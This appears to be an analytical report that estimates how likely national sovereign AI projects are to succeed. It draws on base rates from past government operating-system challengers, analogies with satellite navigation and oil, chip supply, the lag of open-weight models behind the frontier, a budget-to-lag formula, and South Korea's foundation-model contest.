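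Some of the evidence that reference classes improve forecasts comes from experiments. In one, new college students expected on average to do better than 84 per cent of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average rating was 20 per cent lower, which was more accurate but still too high. Evidence from real projects mostly shows how inaccurate ordinary forecasts are. Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data cost on average 44.7 per cent more than forecast and carried 51.4 per cent fewer passengers. But none of the several hundred forecasts he had reviewed used a reference class, so they cannot show how much using one would have improved them.

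He attributes the errors to planners who are honestly optimistic and planners who exaggerate the benefits to win funding. A base rate corrects both kinds of error if the people in charge want an accurate forecast. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park asks whether a method designed for honest mistakes has worked in the public sector, where Britain made it compulsory for major projects. A ministry bidding for a national AI budget has the same reasons to exaggerate as one bidding for a railway.

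Reference class forecasting is weakest where precedents are scarce. Flyvbjerg accepts that it may miss outcomes with no historical precedent, and that new technologies make the right class harder to choose. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), finding comparable projects with valid data is the hardest and slowest part. Comparable cases are much easier to find in company finance, where *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) could draw on a class of 1,073 firms to forecast Amazon's sales growth.

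### Forecasting from a handful of analogies

Forecasting from sixteen cases is partly statistics and partly argument by analogy. Analogies are easy to misuse because people tend to find one that supports their view and stop looking. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives the example of a proposed oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. The US environmental regulator approved it based on a single comparison with the Welsh port of Milford Haven, which had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude.

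Their remedy is to make the comparison in stages. An administrator describes the situation and recruits experts. The experts list as many past cases as they can, rate each out of ten for similarity, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. The administrator, rather than the experts, then makes the forecast by a fixed rule, which is to predict whatever happened in the most similar case.

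Green and Armstrong tried this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, most of them disguised so that the experts would not recognise them. Random guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Experts were right 32 per cent of the time using their own judgement and 46 per cent using the structured method. Experts using the method were right 56 per cent of the time if they could think of at least two analogies, and 38 per cent if they could think of only one.

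In 22 instances, an expert's forecast contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Those forecasts were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule applied to the same analogies was right 45 per cent of the time. So a forecaster whose forecast contradicts the past cases should write down why.

This evidence is still thin. It covers only eight conflicts, and experts who can recall several analogies may also know more in other ways. In an earlier study that Green and Armstrong cite, a similar technique forecast the results of sales promotions no better than an experienced buyer did. The choice of comparison cases can also determine the forecast. When Green and Armstrong applied their method to global warming, they described the target as an "alarm", and a search for past alarms will probably find many false ones. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting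 principles*, liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed".

### The arithmetic

Dividing successes by attempts gives a base rate of 2 in 16, or 12.5 per cent, for an own product and zero for a rival. Zero can't be right, because it would mean that a seventeenth attempt was certain to fail.

One correction is Laplace's rule, which puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds, after *s* successes in *n* attempts, at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It assumes that, before any attempts, every success rate between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The Jeffreys estimate adds half a success and half a failure, which gives (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1). For an own product, Laplace's rule gives 3/18, or 17 per cent, and the Jeffreys estimate is 2.5/17, or 15 per cent. For a rival, they give 6 and 3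 per cent.

Sixteen cases are too few to establish a precise rate. The usual textbook formula for a margin of error is unreliable for samples this small. For 2 in 16 it gives a range from minus 4 to 29 per cent, and for 0 in 16 it gives exactly zero with no margin of error. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends other intervals for samples of forty or fewer, including the Jeffreys interval. The last column below uses the limits published there. If the cases were a fair sample, the true rate would lie in that range with about 95 per cent probability.

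| Outcome | Count | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All sixteen** | | | | |
| Adaptation or better at some time | 15 of 16 | 89% | 91% | 74–99% |
| Still on phones or PCs in 2026 | 6 of 16 | 39% | 38% | 17–62% |
| Own product at some time | 2 of 16 | 17% | 15% | 3–34% |
| Own product in 2026 | 1 of 16 | 11% | 9% | 1–26% |
| Rival | 0 of 16 | 6% | 3% | 0–14% |
| **Middle powers only** | | | | |
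| Still on phones or PCs in 2026 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% | 20–80% |
| Own product at some time | 1 of 8 | 20% | 17% | 1–45% |
| Own product in 2026 | 0 of 8 | 10% | 6% | 0–26% |
| Rival | 0 of 8 | 10% | 6% | 0–26% |

The eight middle-power cases are BTRON, WIPI, LiMux, GendBuntu, Astra, Aurora, Tizen and Sailfish. Sailfish comes from Finland, which is small for a middle power, but dropping it would change little.

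Laplace's rule gives middle powers a 10 per cent chance of producing a rival, compared with 6 per cent for the whole group, although neither has ever produced one. The middle powers' figure is higher only because they have fewer cases (eight), so the imaginary success that the rule adds counts for more. The 10 per cent therefore mostly reflects Laplace's starting assumption rather than evidence about middle powers.

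The rates also depend on when the forecaster measures survival. Eleven of the sixteen systems lasted at least five years, but only six are still on phones or PCs. Red Flag and LiMux each failed after fourteen years, so a forecaster who checked at five years would have counted both as survivors.

### The cases nobody remembers

Most of these systems are in the table because journalists or courts wrote about them. It leaves out less famous ones such as Turkey's Pardus, India's BOSS, Cuba's Nova, Russia's RED OS and Asianux, a Linux version that companies from several Asian countries developed together until 2015. None of these is known to have held a tenth of its home market. If ten such systems were added and all fell short, the count for own products would be 2 in 26. Laplace's rule would give 11 per cent, with an interval from 2 to 23 per cent.

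The list also omits a famous success, Android, which was a challenger in 2008, when Nokia, BlackBerry and Microsoft already had phone operating systems. Leaving it out can be defended because no company yet dominated the market for touchscreen phones. But adding this one case would raise the Jeffreys estimate for a rival from 3 to 8 per cent.

A larger dataset provides a check on the operating-system cases. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has tracked government policies on open-source software for two decades. Its report *Government Open Source Policies* (Lewis, 2010) lists 354 initiatives from 2000 to 2009, of which governments had approved 245, or 69 per cent. That is far higher than the success rate for the operating systems, but most of these policies only encouraged open-source software or paid for research. Of the 54 that would have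 required its use, governments had approved 16, rejected 17 and left 21 pending. The approval rate for mandates is therefore 30 per cent if the pending ones count as failures and 48 per cent if they are excluded.

An approved policy also doesn't guarantee a working system. The survey deliberately leaves out governments' decisions to buy or use the software. One entry from 2004 records that a fifth of the computers in Brazil's ministries ran Linux and other open-source software, and that the share should reach 100 per cent within months. The survey counts this as approved whether or not that happened. InternetNews' *Open Source As Policy* reported that none of the mandates in an early edition had come into force.

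CSIS's *Government's Role in Promoting Open Source Software* (2023) extends the count to 669 national initiatives between 1999 and 2022, and mandatory purchasing again has the highest failure rate. Part of the reason is that parliaments publish their failed bills, while ministries rarely announce the plans they drop. The coding rules also contribute, because an old announcement with no later news stays "approved", while a bill with no news for two years becomes "failed" (CSIS, *Government Open Source Software Policies*).

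So the survey can't provide a success rate for operating systems, but it does show how many projects never reach the stage at which the sixteen begin. Every system in the table except BTRON reached real users. The rates above are therefore better suited to an AI project that already has a working model, and they overstate the chances of one that has only an announcement and a budget.

### Sixteen cases, fewer lessons

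The formulas assume that the attempts were independent, but they were not. Windows Phone, YunOS, Firefox OS, Sailfish, the Fire Phone and Tizen all reached phone buyers between 2010 and 2015 and faced the same two leaders, so their failures are closer to one observation than to six. Aurora descends from Sailfish, and five of the government systems are versions of desktop Linux and lack the same applications. If the sixteen cases carry about as much information as eight independent ones, the interval for an own product widens from 3–34 per cent to 1–45 per cent.

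CSIS's longer list has the same problem. Argentina's Bill of Free Software expired in 2002, was reintroduced and expired again in 2004, then was reintroduced and expired a third time. The 2010 survey records this one proposal as three failures.

The definition of success changes the result even more. If only a challenger's own product counts, and it must still hold its share in 2026, HarmonyOS is the only success in 16 cases. Without the requirement to hold a tenth of the market for two years, YunOS also counts, as does OS/2 on its worldwide share. Giving Kylin and Astra the benefit of the doubt adds two more, and counting Tizen's use on televisions adds another. Together with HarmonyOS and WIPI, that makes 7 in 16. The success rate therefore ranges from 6 to 44 per cent, depending on choices that all sound reasonable.

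### Captive demand, cut-offs and market size

Captive demand seems to keep systems alive, but the evidence is weak. Of the eight systems that had it, or were meant to, four are still on phones or PCs, compared with two of the eight without it. If captive demand made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30 per cent of the time. Captive demand has not often led to a large market share, and WIPI is the clear exception.

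The result for cut-offs is more striking. All three systems whose users lost foreign suppliers are still in use, compared with three of the other thirteen, a difference that would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. This does not establish that a cut-off makes a national system last, because Astra and Aurora already had captive users before 2022, and four years is a short test. The table also allows at least ten comparisons, since it has five conditions (code, captive demand, cut-off, hardware and home market) and at least two outcomes. Across ten independent comparisons, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck is about 30 per cent.

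The success rates in the table don't differ by market size. One of the eight American and Chinese systems became an own product, and so did one of the eight from middle powers. The argument that a large home market helps therefore rests on how HarmonyOS attracted developers. The only middle-power system to reach that grade, WIPI, did so under a law that covered the whole market. Excluding WIPI leaves 0 in 7, which isn't conclusive, because seven failures in a row would still happen about a fifth of the time if the true success rate were one in five.

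The conditions that make HarmonyOS look predictable in hindsight were also present in other cases. Huawei had a huge home market, its own phones and a friendly state, and it had already been cut off from Google. But Alibaba had the same home market, Samsung and IBM made their own devices, and Russia's developers had a friendly state and a cut-off. Five yes-or-no conditions give 32 possible combinations, twice the number of cases, so some combination will nearly always fit one success and nothing else. A fairer test is to estimate Huawei's chance from the other fifteen cases. One of them, WIPI, reached the own product grade, so Laplace's rule gives Huawei a 2/17 chance, or about 12 per cent.

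## Checking whether the comparison with AI holds

The base rates from the sixteen operating systems apply to AI only if the leading models are hard to replace for the same reasons Windows and Android were, and this is only partly true. A new model doesn't need an app store, so it avoids the obstacle that stopped most challengers. But it needs scarce imported chips, and it competes with products that improve every few months.

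### Free foundations and fast ageing

Most of the challengers built on free code from Linux or Android. Operating systems also age slowly, and many Russian firms still run copies of Windows that Microsoft stopped supporting for them in 2022. An office that stopped updating its AI in March 2022 would now be using a model older than the first ChatGPT.

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the pace of AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. Models without that ability had gained 6 points a year. For scale, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models, at about 8 points.

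Fast ageing makes the upper grades of independence harder to reach, because users compare a national model with the latest foreign one. It matters less for the operation grade, because an old model can still do what it did when it was new, and doing the same tasks gets much cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of running a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. At Roodman's rate, a workload that costs $1 million a year today would cost about $6,000 in two years. A ministry that wants a model to sort letters or translate forms can therefore reach and keep that level of independence quite cheaply.

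### Switching between models

People can switch chatbots by opening a different website, whereas moving from an iPhone to a Windows Phone meant buying a new device and losing favourite apps. Switching is harder for a company that has built a model into its own software, since it must retest its instructions and fix whatever the new model handles differently, but it doesn't have to rewrite the software. People can use a model before anyone writes applications for it, so its developer does not face the applications barrier.

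This makes it easier to win a tenth of the home market but harder to keep it. HarmonyOS keeps its users partly because they own Huawei phones and have their banking apps on them, while a national chatbot has no similar lock-in. Captive demand is also weaker. A government can order its staff to use a national model, and it will have far fewer missing applications to deal with than Munich had. But any employee with a phone can ask a foreign chatbot instead. Agents may bring back some of the barriers that operating systems had.

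### Who decides whether there is a next open-weight model

A free licence lets anyone go on using and changing the Linux code already published, and thousands of programmers at competing companies write the next version, so Linux would continue if any one of them stopped. An open-weight model is a finished product from a single developer, so its users can't count on getting the next version.

Adaptations to a model also carry over less well than adaptations to an operating system. When a new version of Ubuntu comes out, the Gendarmerie's technicians can apply their changes to it. A government that has trained Llama further on its national language has to repeat the training on its next base model, although it can reuse the data and tests.

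Woodward and Rogoyski note that leadership in open-weight models has already shifted from American companies such as Meta, which pioneered these releases, to Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-run future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A company with that little revenue may one day decide that it can't afford to give away its best model.

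Governments may also stop the release of open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, which found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking. In autumn tests by Epoch, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5 lost its foreign users in June over a milder finding. Washington and Beijing cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but either could forbid its companies to publish new ones. Washington could also penalise allies' companies for using Chinese weights.

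On balance, open weights make operation and adaptation easier to achieve than they were with operating systems, but less certain to last. A government that plans to rely on other countries' open weights should keep copies of the best ones and assume that new releases may stop.

### Chips

Challengers to Windows could run on the same widely sold PCs as Windows, and Munich's civil servants didn't need better machines to use Linux. Even Huawei, which had severe problems with chips, needed the chips for phones it sold at a profit.

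AI developers need large quantities of specialized hardware. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that American firms design most advanced AI chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Countries need this hardware even to run a model that someone else has trained. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights fill the memory of fifteen Nvidia B200 chips, or about eight with heavier compression, and serving users takes additional memory. The weights are free to download, but most countries have to import the hardware needed to run them.

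The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart and colleagues, who use Epoch's import data. That leaves roughly 18 per cent for all other countries. The American share is rising and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but they were less powerful. Epoch relies on customs records and on the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so it may undercount chips that China makes for itself. American cloud companies presumably own some of the computing power in other countries, which would help to explain why CNAS credits the United States and China with 90 per cent.

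A country that buys chips only once will see its share of the world's computing power shrink quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, a centre large enough to make up 1 per cent of it when construction starts will make up about 0.15 per cent when it opens. Such a centre also costs $38 billion up front, more than twice what Huawei spent on HarmonyOS in over a decade.

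Japan's planned Noetra cluster, a well-funded national effort, would have 27,500 Nvidia chips. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a unit. Even if each Noetra chip did the work of ten H100s, the cluster would have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's computing power.

Money spent on chips can also be wasted if a country lacks the other ingredients. Singh and Sengupta build this into a formal planning model, in which a country's control over models depends on its spending on them plus a bonus proportional to the product of its data capacity and its computing capacity. A country with plenty of chips but no usable data therefore gets no bonus. They assume this relationship without testing it, but it fits how developers work.

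Dependence on foreign chips is the clearest reason that AI is harder than the operating-system record suggests. Of the sixteen challengers, only Huawei, after 2019, needed a foreign government's continuing approval to buy the machines on which it wrote its next version. Even China depends on foreign suppliers for chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain.

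### How far open-weight models trail

A government can use the best open-weight model without training anything, so that model's lag shows how far behind such a government would be. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about language models, measured the lag on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time.

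Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A middle power that avoids Chinese models, whether by choice or under American pressure, therefore nearly doubles its lag.

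Other measurements give longer lags, especially for hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch's index for cyber tasks in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made similar comparisons since 2023, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap has narrowed. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's other estimates.

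| Date | Measured by | Kind of test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |
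| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months (Chinese), 6 months (American) |

Part of the difference comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to what a user would notice. Estimates can also differ widely for the same model. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, but on a composite of four tests from the research firm SemiAnalysis, it was the first open model to overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then well over a year old.

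Measuring a model's lag in months can also fail to show how badly it does on the hardest tasks. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model yet at attacking V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. But it did not gain full control in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in about 20. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got those results.

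There is no sign that the gap is about to close. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line to the day the lag would reach zero, though he had some doubts about the method. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days for that date.

A lag of three to seven months helps a government that is content to run or adapt existing models, but it makes things harder for one that trains its own from scratch, because the new model has to beat those anyone can download. Almost all the models in these comparisons come from the United States or China, so the table doesn't show how well a middle power's own model would do.

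### What a training budget buys

A simple model gives a rough answer. It is the author's own and comes from no published source. Suppose that the most expensive training run today costs *C*, and that the cost of such a run grows *g*-fold a year. The run that was at the frontier *L* years ago then cost *C*/*g*^*L* at the time. Reproducing its result is cheaper now, because chips and methods have improved. If the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls *a*-fold a year, the same result costs *C*/(*g* × *a*)^*L* today. A developer with a budget of *B* can afford a model that is *L* years behind when that cost equals *B*, which gives

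*L* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g* × *a*)

If *C* is $1 billion, *g* is 3.5 and *a* is 2.8, a budget of $50 million gives a lag of about 16 months, and a budget of $200 million gives a lag of about 8 months.

Newer estimates change these inputs. Epoch AI still estimates that the cost of frontier training rises 3.5-fold a year, the top of Woodward and Rogoyski's range of 2 to 3.5. The value of *a* combines better chips with software progress, which reduces the computing needed to reach the same result. Chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, which the figure of 2.8 leaves out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of software progress: a halving of the computing needed every eight months (2.8-fold a year), a threefold yearly gain, and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Combining threefold software progress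 with the 1.49-fold chip improvement makes *a* about 4.5.

The figure for software is very uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that better training data may account for most of the progress. The highest estimate is for developers who are catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, uses only the model that reached each level with the least computing so far, and finds that the computing needed falls about 60-fold a year.

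The cost of the most expensive run is also uncertain, because the leading companies rarely publish it. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, which put it in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That means the cost has about doubled each year, well below growth of 3.5 times a year. Either growth has slowed or the estimates are missing the newest runs, and the companies' secrecy makes the second more likely.

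| Inputs | Lag with $50 million | Lag with $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| *C* $1 billion, *g* 3.5, *a* 2.8 | 16 months | 8 months |
| *C* $1 billion, *g* 3.5, *a* 4.5 | 13 months | 7 months |
| *C* $500 million, *g* 3.5, *a* 4.5 | 10 months | 4 months |
| *C* $500 million, *g* 2, *a* 4.5 | 13 months | 5 months |
| *C* $1 billion, *g* 3.5, software gains of 60-fold | 6 months | 3 months |

With the inputs in the second row, each doubling of the budget shortens the lag by three months. A lag of six months, the limit for the rival grade, requires about a quarter of the leader's spending, or $250 million. But the leader's spending keeps growing, so the same lag would cost about $875 million a year later and $3 billion the year after that. A government with an annual budget fixed at $200 million would fall another five and a half months behind each year. No operating-system challenger faced costs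 that grew this fast, because a new version of Linux or Windows did not cost three and a half times as much as the last.

The most important omission is computing for research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs that produced released models took about 10 per cent of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generated training data and models that were never released. If a national project has $200 million for all of its computing, only $20 million to $45 million may reach the final run. With that much for the final run, the lag is 14 to 17 months instead of the 7 shown in the table.

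Leaving out research matters less when the comparison uses each side's total research spending, because the formula depends only on the ratio between them. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, Z.ai $216 million in the year to mid-2025 and MiniMax $141 million in the year to September 2025. With the second row's rates, the formula puts Z.ai about 14 months behind and MiniMax about 16. But Z.ai's recent models were only four to seven months behind on the hacking tests, so the formula seems to overstate a good follower's lag by a factor of two or more. With MIRI's 60-fold rate, it would put Z.ai 6.6 months behind, which is within the observed range. One match is weak support, especially as Z.ai probably spent more on its 2026 models than on its 2025 models.

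Followers can do better than their budgets suggest because they learn from the leaders. They read published research, skip experiments that others have already run, and train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. IBM had no such shortcut when it tried to copy Windows. But distillation requires access to the leading model, so a country that has been cut off from that model can't use it. Denain and Wu are also cautious about whether followers save on research at all, since Z.ai's split between research and final training runs was similar to OpenAI's.

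Other factors the formula omits make the lag longer. It has no term for staff, and the people who know how to run training on ten thousand chips are few and very well paid. It also assumes that a follower can use the leaders' latest methods, but the leaders never publish many of them. A developer that can't get the chips has an infinite lag, however large its budget. As Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached their scores earlier with models they kept private, so every lag measured from public models is a minimum.

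Some of this detail makes little practical difference because national budgets are so small compared with what leading AI companies spend. India's government is putting about $1.14 billion into its IndiaAI Mission, according to Singh and Sengupta. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including both research and serving customers. At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of the mission's whole budget in ten or eleven days.

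### Satellite navigation

Governments have also tried to replace foreign suppliers of satellite navigation, and a forecaster who started from those attempts instead of operating systems would be much more hopeful. The American military owns GPS and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. The European Union built Galileo and China built BeiDou largely because Washington could deny or degrade GPS in a conflict. The argument for a sovereign AI stack since June 2026 has been similar.

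Galileo and BeiDou both succeeded. Galileo began service in December 2016, after a plan to share the cost with private companies collapsed in 2007 and the European Union decided to pay for it alone. BeiDou reached full global coverage in 2020. Most new phones worldwide can receive both. Most phones can also receive Russia's GLONASS, which the Soviet Union began during the Cold War. India's regional system, NavIC, has suffered from failed atomic clocks, and Japan designed its own satellites to work alongside GPS. On a generous count, three of these five satellite navigation attempts came into worldwide use, compared with none of the sixteen operating system attempts counted the same way.

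Phone users never had to choose Galileo. A phone's receiver chip uses several satellite systems at once, and more satellites make the position more accurate, so manufacturers had a reason to add Galileo alongside GPS. The signal is also free to users. Galileo opened 21 years after GPS became fully operational but was still useful because finding a position on a map had not changed much.

An AI developer has only the first of these advantages, and only in part. People can use several models side by side, so a national model does not have to replace its foreign competitors. But they pick one for each task. A model that became available 21 months late, let alone 21 years, would have little to offer anyone who was free to use another.

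Galileo also shows that a system can succeed while one of its inputs comes from abroad. It relied on Russian Soyuz rockets for many of its launches, and after the invasion of Ukraine ended that arrangement, the EU paid the American company SpaceX to launch four satellites in 2024. Buying Nvidia chips for a European data centre is a similar compromise. But the Galileo satellites already in orbit kept working while Europe waited for a rocket, whereas an AI developer waiting for chips falls further behind every month.

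Satellite navigation is therefore a fair precedent for the parts of AI that do not need to keep advancing. A public data centre that runs an adequate model for hospitals and tax offices resembles Galileo, because its users do not need the most advanced models. Satellite navigation is a poor precedent for keeping up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Oil

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with oil. In the twentieth century, American and British companies signed concessions with Middle Eastern governments that gave the companies exclusive rights over oil-bearing land and a good deal of control over the territory. Producing countries took decades to win that control back. When they coordinated production in 1973, importing countries began to fear for their own sovereignty.

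They see a similar relationship in the "sovereign" clouds, data centres and language models that companies now sell to governments. The seller decides what sovereignty means and keeps technical control. To illustrate this, they compare a 1942 Esso map that presented oil as the key to victory with a 2024 Nvidia investor slide that mapped the company's sovereign AI projects around the world.

The comparison fails at an important point, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies came to the producing countries for the oil, but foreign AI companies bring the valuable technology with them, and the host government is their customer. A government that expropriated an oil field still had the oil, whereas one that expropriated an American data centre would have chips that lose value every year and no agreed way of getting more. Yew and colleagues answer that the sellers may also be extracting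 something, chiefly data. They recommend that governments trace their data as a resource and measure how much technology the sellers transfer.

Countries that owned their oil did not always control the industry. Iran nationalised its industry in 1951, but a British-led boycott kept it from selling its crude, and after the 1953 coup a consortium of foreign companies took over production. Saudi Arabia bought out its American partners in stages and did not own all of Aramco until 1980, 47 years after granting the concession.

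The oil precedent suits countries that hold something the AI industry can't easily get elsewhere. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Gulf states have cheap energy. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. They find that national strategies tend to cover visible end products, such as language models, and leave out materials, packaging and networking hardware. They also separate what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions in the chain but only one is on Swiss soil, while Vietnam's companies hold one and its territory hosts four. A government doesn't necessarily control either kind of position, as Iran's experience with its oil showed.

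Singh and Sengupta instead think AI may follow electricity and the internet, which began under the control of individual states and grew into networks that no single state controls. But most countries that joined international grids kept their own power stations, and could still run some of them when a neighbour cut the connection. This is an argument for countries owning enough hardware to run a model domestically.

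These precedents give little support to a middle power hoping to become a rival. Galileo is the only case in which a group of middle powers matched the leader worldwide, and that leader was barely improving. For a country that wants its own product, operating systems remain the closest comparison, because users in both markets can switch to a competitor. AI lacks the applications barrier, which is a reason to raise the historical rate a little, but the cost of keeping up is a reason to lower it. That cost probably outweighs the missing barrier for any government that insists on training from scratch.

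## Measuring national AI model projects against the frontier

Most governments that fund sovereign AI are not trying to build a leading model. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), an August update to an index kept by the think tank CNAS, counts 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. CNAS classes 59 per cent of them as infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes that give researchers access to chips, 32 per cent as models and 9 per cent as data. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it made up 80 per cent of the projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026.

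### How CNAS counts a project

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a methodology memo, lists three tests for including a project. The government must have backed it with a formal document, such as a law, contract or grant, and a material contribution, such as money, land or computing time. The project must explicitly aim to serve national security, the economy, or the country's language and culture. The public contribution must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. Where a government doesn't publish its budgets, CNAS researchers judge from the number of chips or the size of the model. They exclude the United States and China, projects that started before December 2022, and contracts that mainly buy ordinary commercial AI services.

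CNAS deliberately set low thresholds for inclusion so that poor countries would not be mistaken for unambitious ones. As a result, a $250,000 language dataset and Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud each count as one project. Projects count from the day they are announced, so the total shows how many projects governments have started. Only a few places, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programmes in all three of computing, models and data, and 40 per cent of the countries in the index have just one project.

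The index lists 21 models trained from scratch among about 63 model projects, or a third. That is a safer figure than the one in the August update, which gives the share as about 40 per cent, a new high. The August figure may rest on an older total. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the people who compile the index, also counts 21 from-scratch projects in January 2026, when there were 50 model projects in all, which would be 42 per cent.

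About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for the Chinese model Kimi K3. CNAS states that all the from-scratch models lag far behind the frontier.

The supply of models to adapt is becoming less certain. Meta, whose Llama is still the most common base, has decided that its newer Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its present form. Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach to Qwen, which national projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use. National projects could fill part of the gap, because 43 of the 50 that Consensus Drift examined had released their weights or promised to, but demand from abroad would depend on how good the models are.

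### The rules of South Korea's contest

South Korea is the easiest country to measure, because its science ministry runs a public contest with written rules, scheduled eliminations and published scores. Koreans call it Dokpamo, short for the Korean for "independent AI foundation model". The ministry launched the project in June 2025 and chose five teams that August: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI (an offshoot of a games company) and the start-up Upstage. The state gives the teams chips and data, and drops the weakest after each round of judging. The last two are to receive support until the end of 2027.

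The goal is unusually precise for a sovereign AI project. According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), the final models should reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading global models of the previous six months. A team that met this goal would be close to the six-month lag that the rival grade allows. Because the comparison models keep changing, a team can improve and still fall further behind the target.

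The ministry also set a minimum standard of independence: teams could borrow published designs but had to train the parameters themselves from scratch. In January 2026 it removed one of the strongest entrants, Naver Cloud, under this rule. Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs the country's biggest search engine, had scored well enough to stay in, but its model used a vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers, from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that the core of the model was its own and that reusing such a component was normal practice. The ministry also removed NC AI, which had scored lowest.

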